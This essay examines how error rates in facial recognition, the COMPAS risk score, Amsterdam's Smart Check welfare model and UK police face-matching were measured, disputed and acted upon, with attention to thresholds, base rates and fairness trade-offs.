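Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), called the second audit misleading. His response, AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, came out the day after the audit. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarizes her reply.

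Wood argued that the audit tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, while police use facial recognition, which looks for the same person in different photos. Buolamwini replied that police can use a person's apparent sex to narrow a search and that companies should test for harmful bias in any system that analyzes faces.

Amazon was right that the 31.37% is not the share of darker-skinned women whom police would misidentify. ITIF complained that nearly all the press coverage confused classifying gender with identifying people. Reporters interested in mistaken identity needed a different test, such as the one the American Civil Liberties Union ran in 2018. It compared members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the members. VentureBeat reported that 38% of the false matches were people of color and called this a majority, but it would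 have been more useful to compare that figure with the share of Congress who were people of color.

Later evidence supported Buolamwini's wider concern. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell whether two photos showed the same person. False positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. These results don't include an error rate for Rekognition, which Amazon said nobody could download for testing outside its servers.

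Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and Amazon advised police to ignore matches scored below 99%. Amazon's Matt Wood complained that the researchers had not said what threshold they used. They had counted whichever sex the software rated more likely, however low its confidence score.

A confidence threshold can greatly change an error rate. IBM repeated the audit on its new version, counting only answers with a confidence above 99%, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% Raji and Buolamwini reported. In the first audit, Buolamwini and Gebru had found that IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so a high threshold probably excludes more of them from the calculation than any other group. The lower figure is useful to customers who apply the same threshold, as long as IBM also publishes how many faces in each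 group the software leaves unclassified.

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an Amazon Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. It later explained that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the decisions. Amazon's advice had varied, and the watchdog group POGO found a company blog post, published with a police client, that described a threshold of 85%.

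Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the researchers' test. Wood said that the company had since run the new version on more than 12,000 photos of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini answered that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had switched. She pointed out that Amazon had given too little information about its photos for anyone to judge its test.

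Wood also reported that the recognition feature had made no false matches at the 99% threshold in a test against a million images. He didn't say how many true matches it had missed, and a high threshold tends to increase that number.

Amazon's objection that the audit had tested an older version of its product was fair in January 2019, but the company could have answered the audit by publishing the new version's results on the same parliamentary photos, broken down by the same four groups.

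### Sales to police

The audits soon became part of the argument over whether companies should sell face recognition to police. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop these sales. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 AI researchers made the same demand in the spring of 2019. That May, in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) asked Congress to halt police adoption until there were rules for it. She noted that US police departments, unlike those in Britain, did not report how their systems performed in use.

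In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial justice, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature the audit had measured, which guesses a person's sex.

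It's hard to credit the error rates with the companies' 2020 decisions to stop selling facial recognition to police. The decisions came more than two years after the first audit, and the protests put much more immediate pressure on the companies. Microsoft had also cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5% in 2018, so that figure alone would have given it little reason to stop. The audits may still have mattered by informing critics and making the companies' products more controversial.

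An error rate is a good reason to demand a better product but a weak reason to demand a ban, because the company can reduce the errors. Buolamwini told Congress that face-analysis tools could be abused even when accurate. More accurate software might make police surveillance more effective.

Fixing the errors can also create new problems. In 2019, IBM released a million face images to help researchers study a wider range of faces. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reports that IBM's contact with Buolamwini had informed the project. The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people who uploaded them had not agreed to this use.

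### Why companies could act on the number

Some earlier audits had kept the companies anonymous, so customers didn't know which ones to complain to. Buolamwini and Gebru named three competing products, so each company also had to worry about looking worse than its rivals. They had notified the companies privately, which gave the companies time to start work on the problem before reporters called.

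The test was easy to repeat. Each answer was either right or wrong, and the researchers could run the same photos through a new version of a product to see whether it had improved. They didn't need access to the code.

Microsoft's software made no errors on lighter-skinned men in the same test, so the company could hardly argue that the task was too difficult. Its engineers could see from the breakdown which groups had the most errors, then collect more varied photos and retrain the model. Customers could not fix the model themselves, but they could ask for the error rate in each group before signing a contract.

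The audit would have been harder to dispute if it had reported error rates at several confidence thresholds, along with the share of faces left unclassified at each. Raji and Buolamwini agree that future audits should account for thresholds. A police force considering Rekognition would also have needed the same test run on face matching, at the threshold its officers used.

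## COMPAS and Smart Check as tests of risk scores

Microsoft could make fewer errors on darker-skinned women without making more on anyone else, so nobody had to argue about whether its fix was fair. Risk scores are harder to fix. A risk score estimates, for example, how likely a person is to commit a crime or to have filed a faulty benefit claim. Officials usually treat people with high scores more strictly. If two groups have different base rates, the developer generally can't equalize every kind of error between them and has to choose which inequality to leave.

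Journalists ran into this problem in 2016 with COMPAS, a score that US courts use for criminal defendants. Amsterdam ran into it in 2023 with Smart Check, a tool for screening welfare applications. The city stopped using the tool that year.

### What ProPublica counted

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The software uses a defendant's criminal record and questionnaire answers to score their risk of committing a new crime within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Separate scores cover violent crime and failure to appear in court.

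The US attorney general had asked the Sentencing Commission to study whether risk scores were biased. The commission didn't launch a study, so ProPublica did its own. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, kept only the people scored before trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offense within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

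| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The false negative rate is the share of people arrested again whom COMPAS had rated low risk. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who were arrested again were far more likely than Black ones to have a low score.

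The false discovery rate, the share of flagged defendants whom COMPAS got wrong, is 37% for Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% for white defendants (349 of 854). On this measure, COMPAS did slightly worse with white defendants. The 44.9% figure is easy to misread as the false discovery rate for Black defendants.

ProPublica also called the violence score "remarkably unreliable", because only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime. That was still about 1.7 times the average, since about 11% of all the defendants in that analysis had such an arrest. The score carried some information, but a judge who locked up everyone it flagged would have been wrong about four people in five.

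### The developer's reply

Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, answered that COMPAS was unbiased because a higher-risk score was about equally predictive for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score were arrested again. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the data show no racial bias when analysts use the correct statistics. According to ProPublica, the company said the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

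Northpointe was right that a judge, like a clerk reviewing a flagged bank account, needs to know how often a flag is correct. But a defendant who won't reoffend, like an honest bank customer, needs to know the chance of being wrongly flagged, and Northpointe's figures don't give it.

The sharpest academic criticism came from *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. The paper applied a standard from educational testing, under which a test is unbiased if the same score predicts the same outcome in every group. COMPAS came close to meeting this standard. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. The rates were 56% and 53% for medium scores, and 75% and 73% for high scores.

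Some of their other objections are weaker. They complained that ProPublica tested the score on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe designed it for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using it on people awaiting trial, so this is at least as much a criticism of the county. They also objected to merging medium and high scores. When they counted only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. But the ratio between those rates grew from about two to about three, and the score missed so many more people who were later arrested again that its total number of errors rose.

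They had a stronger case when they warned that officials might abandon risk scores for something worse. ProPublica didn't measure how often judges misjudge defendants without a score, so its figures had no human baseline.

### Why the error rates differed

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' numbers are tied together by arithmetic. Her identity uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

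- *p* is the base rate, here the share of the group with a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people with a new arrest. It equals 1 minus the false discovery rate.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

Take a group of *N* people. *Np* of them have a new arrest, and the software flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of those. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

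FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is the formula from the fraud example, rearranged. With the Broward figures, it gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants.

The first term depends only on the base rate, which no software developer controls. If COMPAS had a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, the last two terms would multiply to 0.4 for each group. The false positive rates would still be 42% and 26%, only because the base rates differ.

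The actual gap in false positive rates was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who were later arrested again. A higher miss rate for Black defendants could instead offset the difference in base rates. Chouldechova calculates that, with predictive values held equal, matching the white false positive rate would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants with a new arrest, up from 28%.

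Northpointe could have given up equal predictive values instead. If COMPAS had made errors on Black defendants at the same rates as on white defendants, the number of Black defendants wrongly flagged would have fallen from 805 to about 421. But about 70% of flagged Black defendants would then have been arrested again, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the label as more serious for Black defendants. Equalizing the error rates would probably also require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, which would invite a legal challenge.

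Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated in each group. Of the people who get a score of 30%, for example, 30% have the outcome.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who don't have it get the same average score in both groups.

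All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Suppose a group has base rate *p*, and its average score is *y* for people with the outcome and *x* for people without it. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software.

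### What the gap is evidence of

Different base rates can produce unequal false positive rates on their own, so the gap ProPublica reported is weak evidence that Northpointe built a defective product. It is much better evidence about whom the errors harm. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule in which a higher-risk score brings the maximum penalty and a low score the minimum. If those penalties were ten months apart, Black defendants who never reoffended would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who never reoffended. Equal predictive value in both groups would not prevent this difference.

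Criminal history explains only part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

The base rates are questionable because they count arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, some people in the "no new arrest" rows are reoffenders who weren't caught, and both ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures are wrong. Gender Shades didn't have this problem because the researchers could check each answer against the portrait.

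Philosophers also disagree about which statistic matters. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Chouldechova considers fairness a social and ethical concept that no statistic can settle. Her view seems right to the extent that the choice of statistic depends on what officials do with the score. Unequal false positive rates matter much more when a flag means jail than when it means an offer of drug treatment.

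### The Loomis ruling

The clearest effect of ProPublica's figures was on research. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to increase interest in algorithmic fairness. ProPublica had published its data and calculations, so critics could repeat the analysis, which Amazon's critics could not do with the company's private test of Rekognition.

The figures also reached a court within months. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge cited the assessment as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check it.

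In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let his sentence stand. FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* reproduces the opinion, which cites the Broward analysis and notes that Northpointe disputed it. The court required every presentence report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge of four things:

- Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
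- The score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- Officials must keep monitoring and updating such tools as populations change.

Judges may not use the COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and they must give reasons that support the sentence without it. They may still consider the score when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a judge who thinks supervision is unsafe will often choose prison.

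The citation is better evidence of influence than timing alone, although the court also relied on other studies. But none of the four warnings contains an error rate. Judges learn that some studies have raised questions, but not how often people with high scores are arrested again. Florida's figures might not hold in Wisconsin, so Wisconsin would have had to run its own study to supply that number, as New York had already done.

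Both sides could present the ruling as a win. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), a reprint of ProPublica's report, said that the scores needed warning labels. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the developer, Equivant, said that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Wisconsin judges could keep using COMPAS, and the company continued to offer it after renaming itself.

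### Smart Check's four measures

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of dispute. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had been doing by hand. Dutch officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud, a national scandal over which the government resigned in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported on Smart Check in June 2025, after the city gave them versions of the model and test results. The Pulitzer Center republished the article as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

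Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. Amsterdam trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants and visit their homes, but a flag didn't mean rejection.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four ways of measuring bias in the first version.

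| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

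As with COMPAS, the false discovery rate showed the opposite disparity from the other measures. A larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The city decided to equalize the false positive share because it wanted each group to carry the same burden of needless investigations. This measure understated the bias against applicants with nothing wrong in their files. Non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as measured by the false positive share, but 1.7 times as likely as measured by the false positive rate.

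To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to past cases in which applicants with non-Western nationalities had needed investigation, and more weight to cases in which they hadn't. It did the reverse for Western nationalities. The gap in false positive share nearly disappeared, but the gap in false discovery rate grew. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

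Amsterdam also did something that ProPublica had not, and measured its caseworkers. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This led to more investigations, though the city had hoped for fewer. The model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny, and the bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

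The base rate probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was probably too low for the pilot and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city divided 1,600 applications by group and then by outcome, so some of the numbers were probably small enough for chance to affect them. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The MIT Technology Review article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the manual screening, which would leave no caseworker results from the same period to compare it with.

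Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting contract.

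The published story can't have caused this decision, since it came out a year and a half later. The reporters may still have had some influence. Lighthouse Reports had requested the documents in January 2023, before the pilot began, so officials knew that outsiders might examine the results.

When the city dropped the biased Smart Check model, applications went back to caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but made no systematic attempt to correct. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The bias figures alone gave the city as much reason to retrain its caseworkers as to drop the model. But the model also failed to save any work, and an official who launches a biased algorithm after a national scandal risks more blame than one who keeps a biased process that was already in place.

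### Who could use the numbers

Groot Wassink could act because he had authority over the tool, saw the pilot results and expected to be held responsible for them. No one was in that position with COMPAS. Northpointe controlled the formula but denied that anything was wrong. Broward County could have stopped using the scores, and judges could have given them less weight, but neither could change how the software worked.

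The predictive value is the most useful figure for an individual case. A defense lawyer in Broward could tell a judge that roughly four in ten people with a higher-risk score had no new arrest within two years. The false positive rate doesn't much help one defendant, who can't choose another court, but it gives legislators and civil rights groups a reason to limit what officials may do to people with high scores. Someone worried about future victims would look first at the false negative rate.

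A lesser-known ProPublica finding was easier to act on than any of these. Among people with high scores, 47.5% of women were arrested again, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same label overstated the danger from women. Northpointe already sold a version of the test for women, but Broward County wasn't using it. The county could have fixed this without first settling what fairness means.

Welfare applicants in Amsterdam had less power than the city's consultations implied. A council of benefit recipients and advocates got the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, but officials carried on. Elected city councilors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

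The public record also does not reflect the results. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national algorithm register lists Smart Check as out of use since September 2023. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

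## UK police facial recognition and its false alerts

COMPAS and Smart Check scored people who were already dealing with a court or a welfare office. Some British police cameras scan everyone who walks past, and hardly any of those people are on a police list, so the choice of denominator matters even more than in the fraud example. Police forces usually report false alerts as a share of faces scanned, while critics often prefer to report them as a share of all alerts.

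### Live scans and database searches

In live facial recognition, a camera films passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police or courts are looking for, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Each comparison produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a score reaches the threshold the force has set, nearby officers get an alert and decide what to do. Otherwise the system deletes the image. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live cameras.

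After a crime, police can also take a still from, say, a doorbell camera and search for similar faces in the Police National Database, which includes about 19 million photos of people detained at police stations. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes this system in its *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software. Police make about 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator checks the results and passes any match to an investigator, who must treat it as a lead and not as evidence.

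London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses NEC's NeoFace software for its live cameras, while the national database has used software from Cognitec. An error rate for the database is therefore weak evidence of how often the cameras err. Both products are designed to identify a particular person, unlike the gender classifiers in Gender Shades.

### False alerts per face and per alert

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and got 2,077 alerts, ten of which were false. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, the Met reported this as a false alert rate of 0.0003% of faces, or about 1 in 300,000. The ten false alerts were 0.48% of all alerts, or about 1 in 208.

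The British Transport Police began a facial recognition trial at London stations in February 2026. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance.

The Met's six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, is a useful comparison because it was about the same size. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the pilot covered over 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert.

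| | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts as a share of faces | False alerts as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3,000,000 | 2,067 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Met, Croydon pilot | 470,000 | At least 173 | 1 | 0.0002% | Under 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

Passers-by faced about the same tiny risk of a false alert in all three rows, but alerts in the railway trial were far less reliable for officers deciding whether to stop someone. An officer who trusted every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time in the Met's year but wrong every time in the railway trial.

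The software probably doesn't explain the difference, because the British Transport Police also use NeoFace, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*. At the Met's rate, 330,000 faces would have produced more than 200 correct alerts. Either few people on the watchlist walked through the stations or the cameras missed them. The Met picked Croydon partly for its high crime rate, so more of the people passing its cameras were probably on a list.

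The 100% figure rests on one alert, so a single correct alert would have cut it to 50%. But the lack of correct alerts is a serious problem for anyone paying for the trial. In August, the British Transport Police extended it to November and to Underground stations, according to *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (Police Professional, 2026). By the end of September, they had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

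Most of the Met's facial recognition alerts used to be false. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that University of Essex academics had observed six of the Met's trials and found only eight of 42 matches correct. The Met, which had commissioned the research, attacked the findings. Deployment records cited in the South West Londoner show that 87.5% of its alerts were false in 2020, when it used the cameras at Oxford Circus in central London, and 0.56% in 2025. Critics who still quote the early figures are describing a system whose alerts were false far more often than they are now.

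The Met could have advertised its 0.48% figure, which is a good result and is what an officer would want to know. It instead advertised a percentage with three zeros after the decimal point, which may make people suspect that it picked the largest denominator it could find.

### What counts as a correct alert

The Met's annual figures showed few false alerts, so Big Brother Watch (2025) criticized the correct ones instead, pointing out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The figures support this, since police made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, or 46%.

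But an alert is correct if the software matched the right person, even if police make no arrest. The watchlists also include people whom police want to check on, such as sex offenders living under court-imposed conditions, and they may have committed no new offence. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met arrested 61 people and stopped 30 registered sex offenders, three of whom had broken their conditions.

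The alert figures also leave out everyone on the watchlist who walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. A force can't count these people in ordinary use because it doesn't know who they were. To estimate how many the system misses, it has to run a test with people whose identities it knows.

The number of false alerts also doesn't show how badly each one went. Of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged, officers didn't stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. In February 2024, before that counting period, a Met camera misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime worker. He said officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

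### Eight of the ten were Black

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. Big Brother Watch reported this as 80% and called it "disturbing". The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was "not statistically significant", according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

A large enough imbalance can be statistically significant even in a sample of ten. Whether this one is depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. If false alerts fell at random on passers-by, a quarter of whom were Black, the chance that eight or more of the ten would concern Black people would be about 1 in 2,400. If half were Black, it would be about 5.5%, just above the usual 5% cut-off for significance. So the Met's statement holds as a comparison with the people it scanned only if about half of them were Black. Its news release gives no ethnic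 breakdown of the three million faces, and the force may not have one, because the system deletes the biometrics of people who trigger no alert.

The watchlist could explain some of the imbalance. A passer-by triggers a false alert by resembling someone on it, and most lookalikes share that person's ethnicity and sex. If Black people were over-represented on the Met's watchlists, Black passers-by would get more false alerts even if the software compared every pair of faces equally well.

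The Met also relies on laboratory tests of NeoFace by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. The force sets its threshold at 0.6 or above, typically at 0.64. ID Tech reported that NPL had found one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64, and concluded that the higher setting eliminates any possibility of demographic bias. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because without false positives there are no errors to compare between groups, and the test can't rule out an imbalance among errors as rare as 1 in 300,000. NPL found a significant imbalance at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

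### The test of the national database

The evidence of bias in the database software is much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports searches using photos of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) against about 180,000 custody photos, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The database also held a photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match above the threshold was therefore false.

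| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The middle row shows that 5.5% of the researchers' searches for Black volunteers who weren't in the database returned at least one wrong face. This figure isn't the share of matches that are wrong or a Black pedestrian's chance of being stopped. Some newspapers got this wrong. The Telegraph's headline, listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1305*, was about "facial recognition cameras", and the Morning Star wrote that the software checks live footage of people walking past.

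The person at risk from a false match is someone who becomes a possible suspect because the software returned their old custody photo, not the person in the search photo.

Reporters compared the groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black volunteers was about 140 times the rate for white volunteers. The exact multiple is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has an equally large standard error, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 cuts the ratio to about four, which looks fairer on its own, but more than half of searches for Black volunteers who aren't in the database then return a wrong face.

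The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, refused to tell reporters which threshold police were using. The Home Office did disclose that at that threshold, the software found the right person in over 99% of the test searches where that was possible. In the table, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. Police were therefore probably using a threshold with large gaps between groups. The Home Office described these gaps as bias in "a limited set of circumstances".

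### The threshold that police raised and lowered

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the Home Office published the test in December 2025. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed these events from NPCC documents. The chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the NPCC ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

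Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, 3,500 would return a possible match instead of 14,000. The documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The two percentages don't show how many of the missing matches were correct, so they don't show whether the police lost anything valuable. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.90 removed every false match and still found the right person in 92% of searches. But the volunteers' photos were mostly sharp, and a blurred still from a security camera would tend to get a lower score even when the match is correct. So police may have lost many more correct matches at the higher threshold than the test suggests. They could have found out by checking a few hundred searches that no longer returned a match to see how many had previously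 identified the right person. The reported case for the reversal is based on the number of leads and on forces' complaints.

Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Met's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. The Home Office answers that a false match does no harm if a trained person rejects it. As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from database searches. In January 2026, however, police wrongly arrested an Asian man after a retrospective search. They suspected him of a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited.

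The police inspectorate later examined the human checks at the Home Office's request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, reports that some investigators didn't know the results were only intelligence. Some acted on matches without enough further inquiry. Others uploaded photos that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

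The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only about a week before the public did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). For over a year, most of the people who knew the error rates stood to lose investigative leads if they acted on them.

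The Home Office says it acted on the findings by buying a new algorithm from the company Idemia. The laboratory also tested this algorithm and found settings at which it was accurate with no significant variation between groups. The bias results may have influenced the purchase, but the Home Office might have replaced the Cognitec software anyway, because it dated from 2020 and the Home Office had commissioned the testing partly to guide future investment.

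### Why Essex Police stopped

Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge academics to test its live facial recognition cameras, which use Corsight software. During a real deployment in Chelmsford, 188 actors walked past police vans. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the cameras recognized about half of the actors on the watchlist. The cameras recognized men more often than women, and Black actors significantly more often than actors from other ethnic groups.

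This is a different kind of bias from the one in the database. The main finding is about correct matches, so it directly affects people on the watchlist. A wanted Black person was more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, thought this warranted further investigation. Essex Police could in principle fix the disparity by getting better at recognizing everyone else, which would also help the force.

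False matches were rare, but four of the six involved Black actors, who made up a quarter of the sample. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be chance alone. If errors were random, Black actors would account for four or more of the six a little under 4% of the time. The Met had dismissed a bigger imbalance in a slightly larger sample. The Cambridge team could judge this better because it knew who had walked past the cameras.

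Essex paused its deployments, worked with the supplier to update the software and asked for another academic assessment. The force gave the potential bias as its reason for pausing, so the study probably prompted the decision. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the ICO mentioned it in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). By then, the force said it was confident enough to start again.

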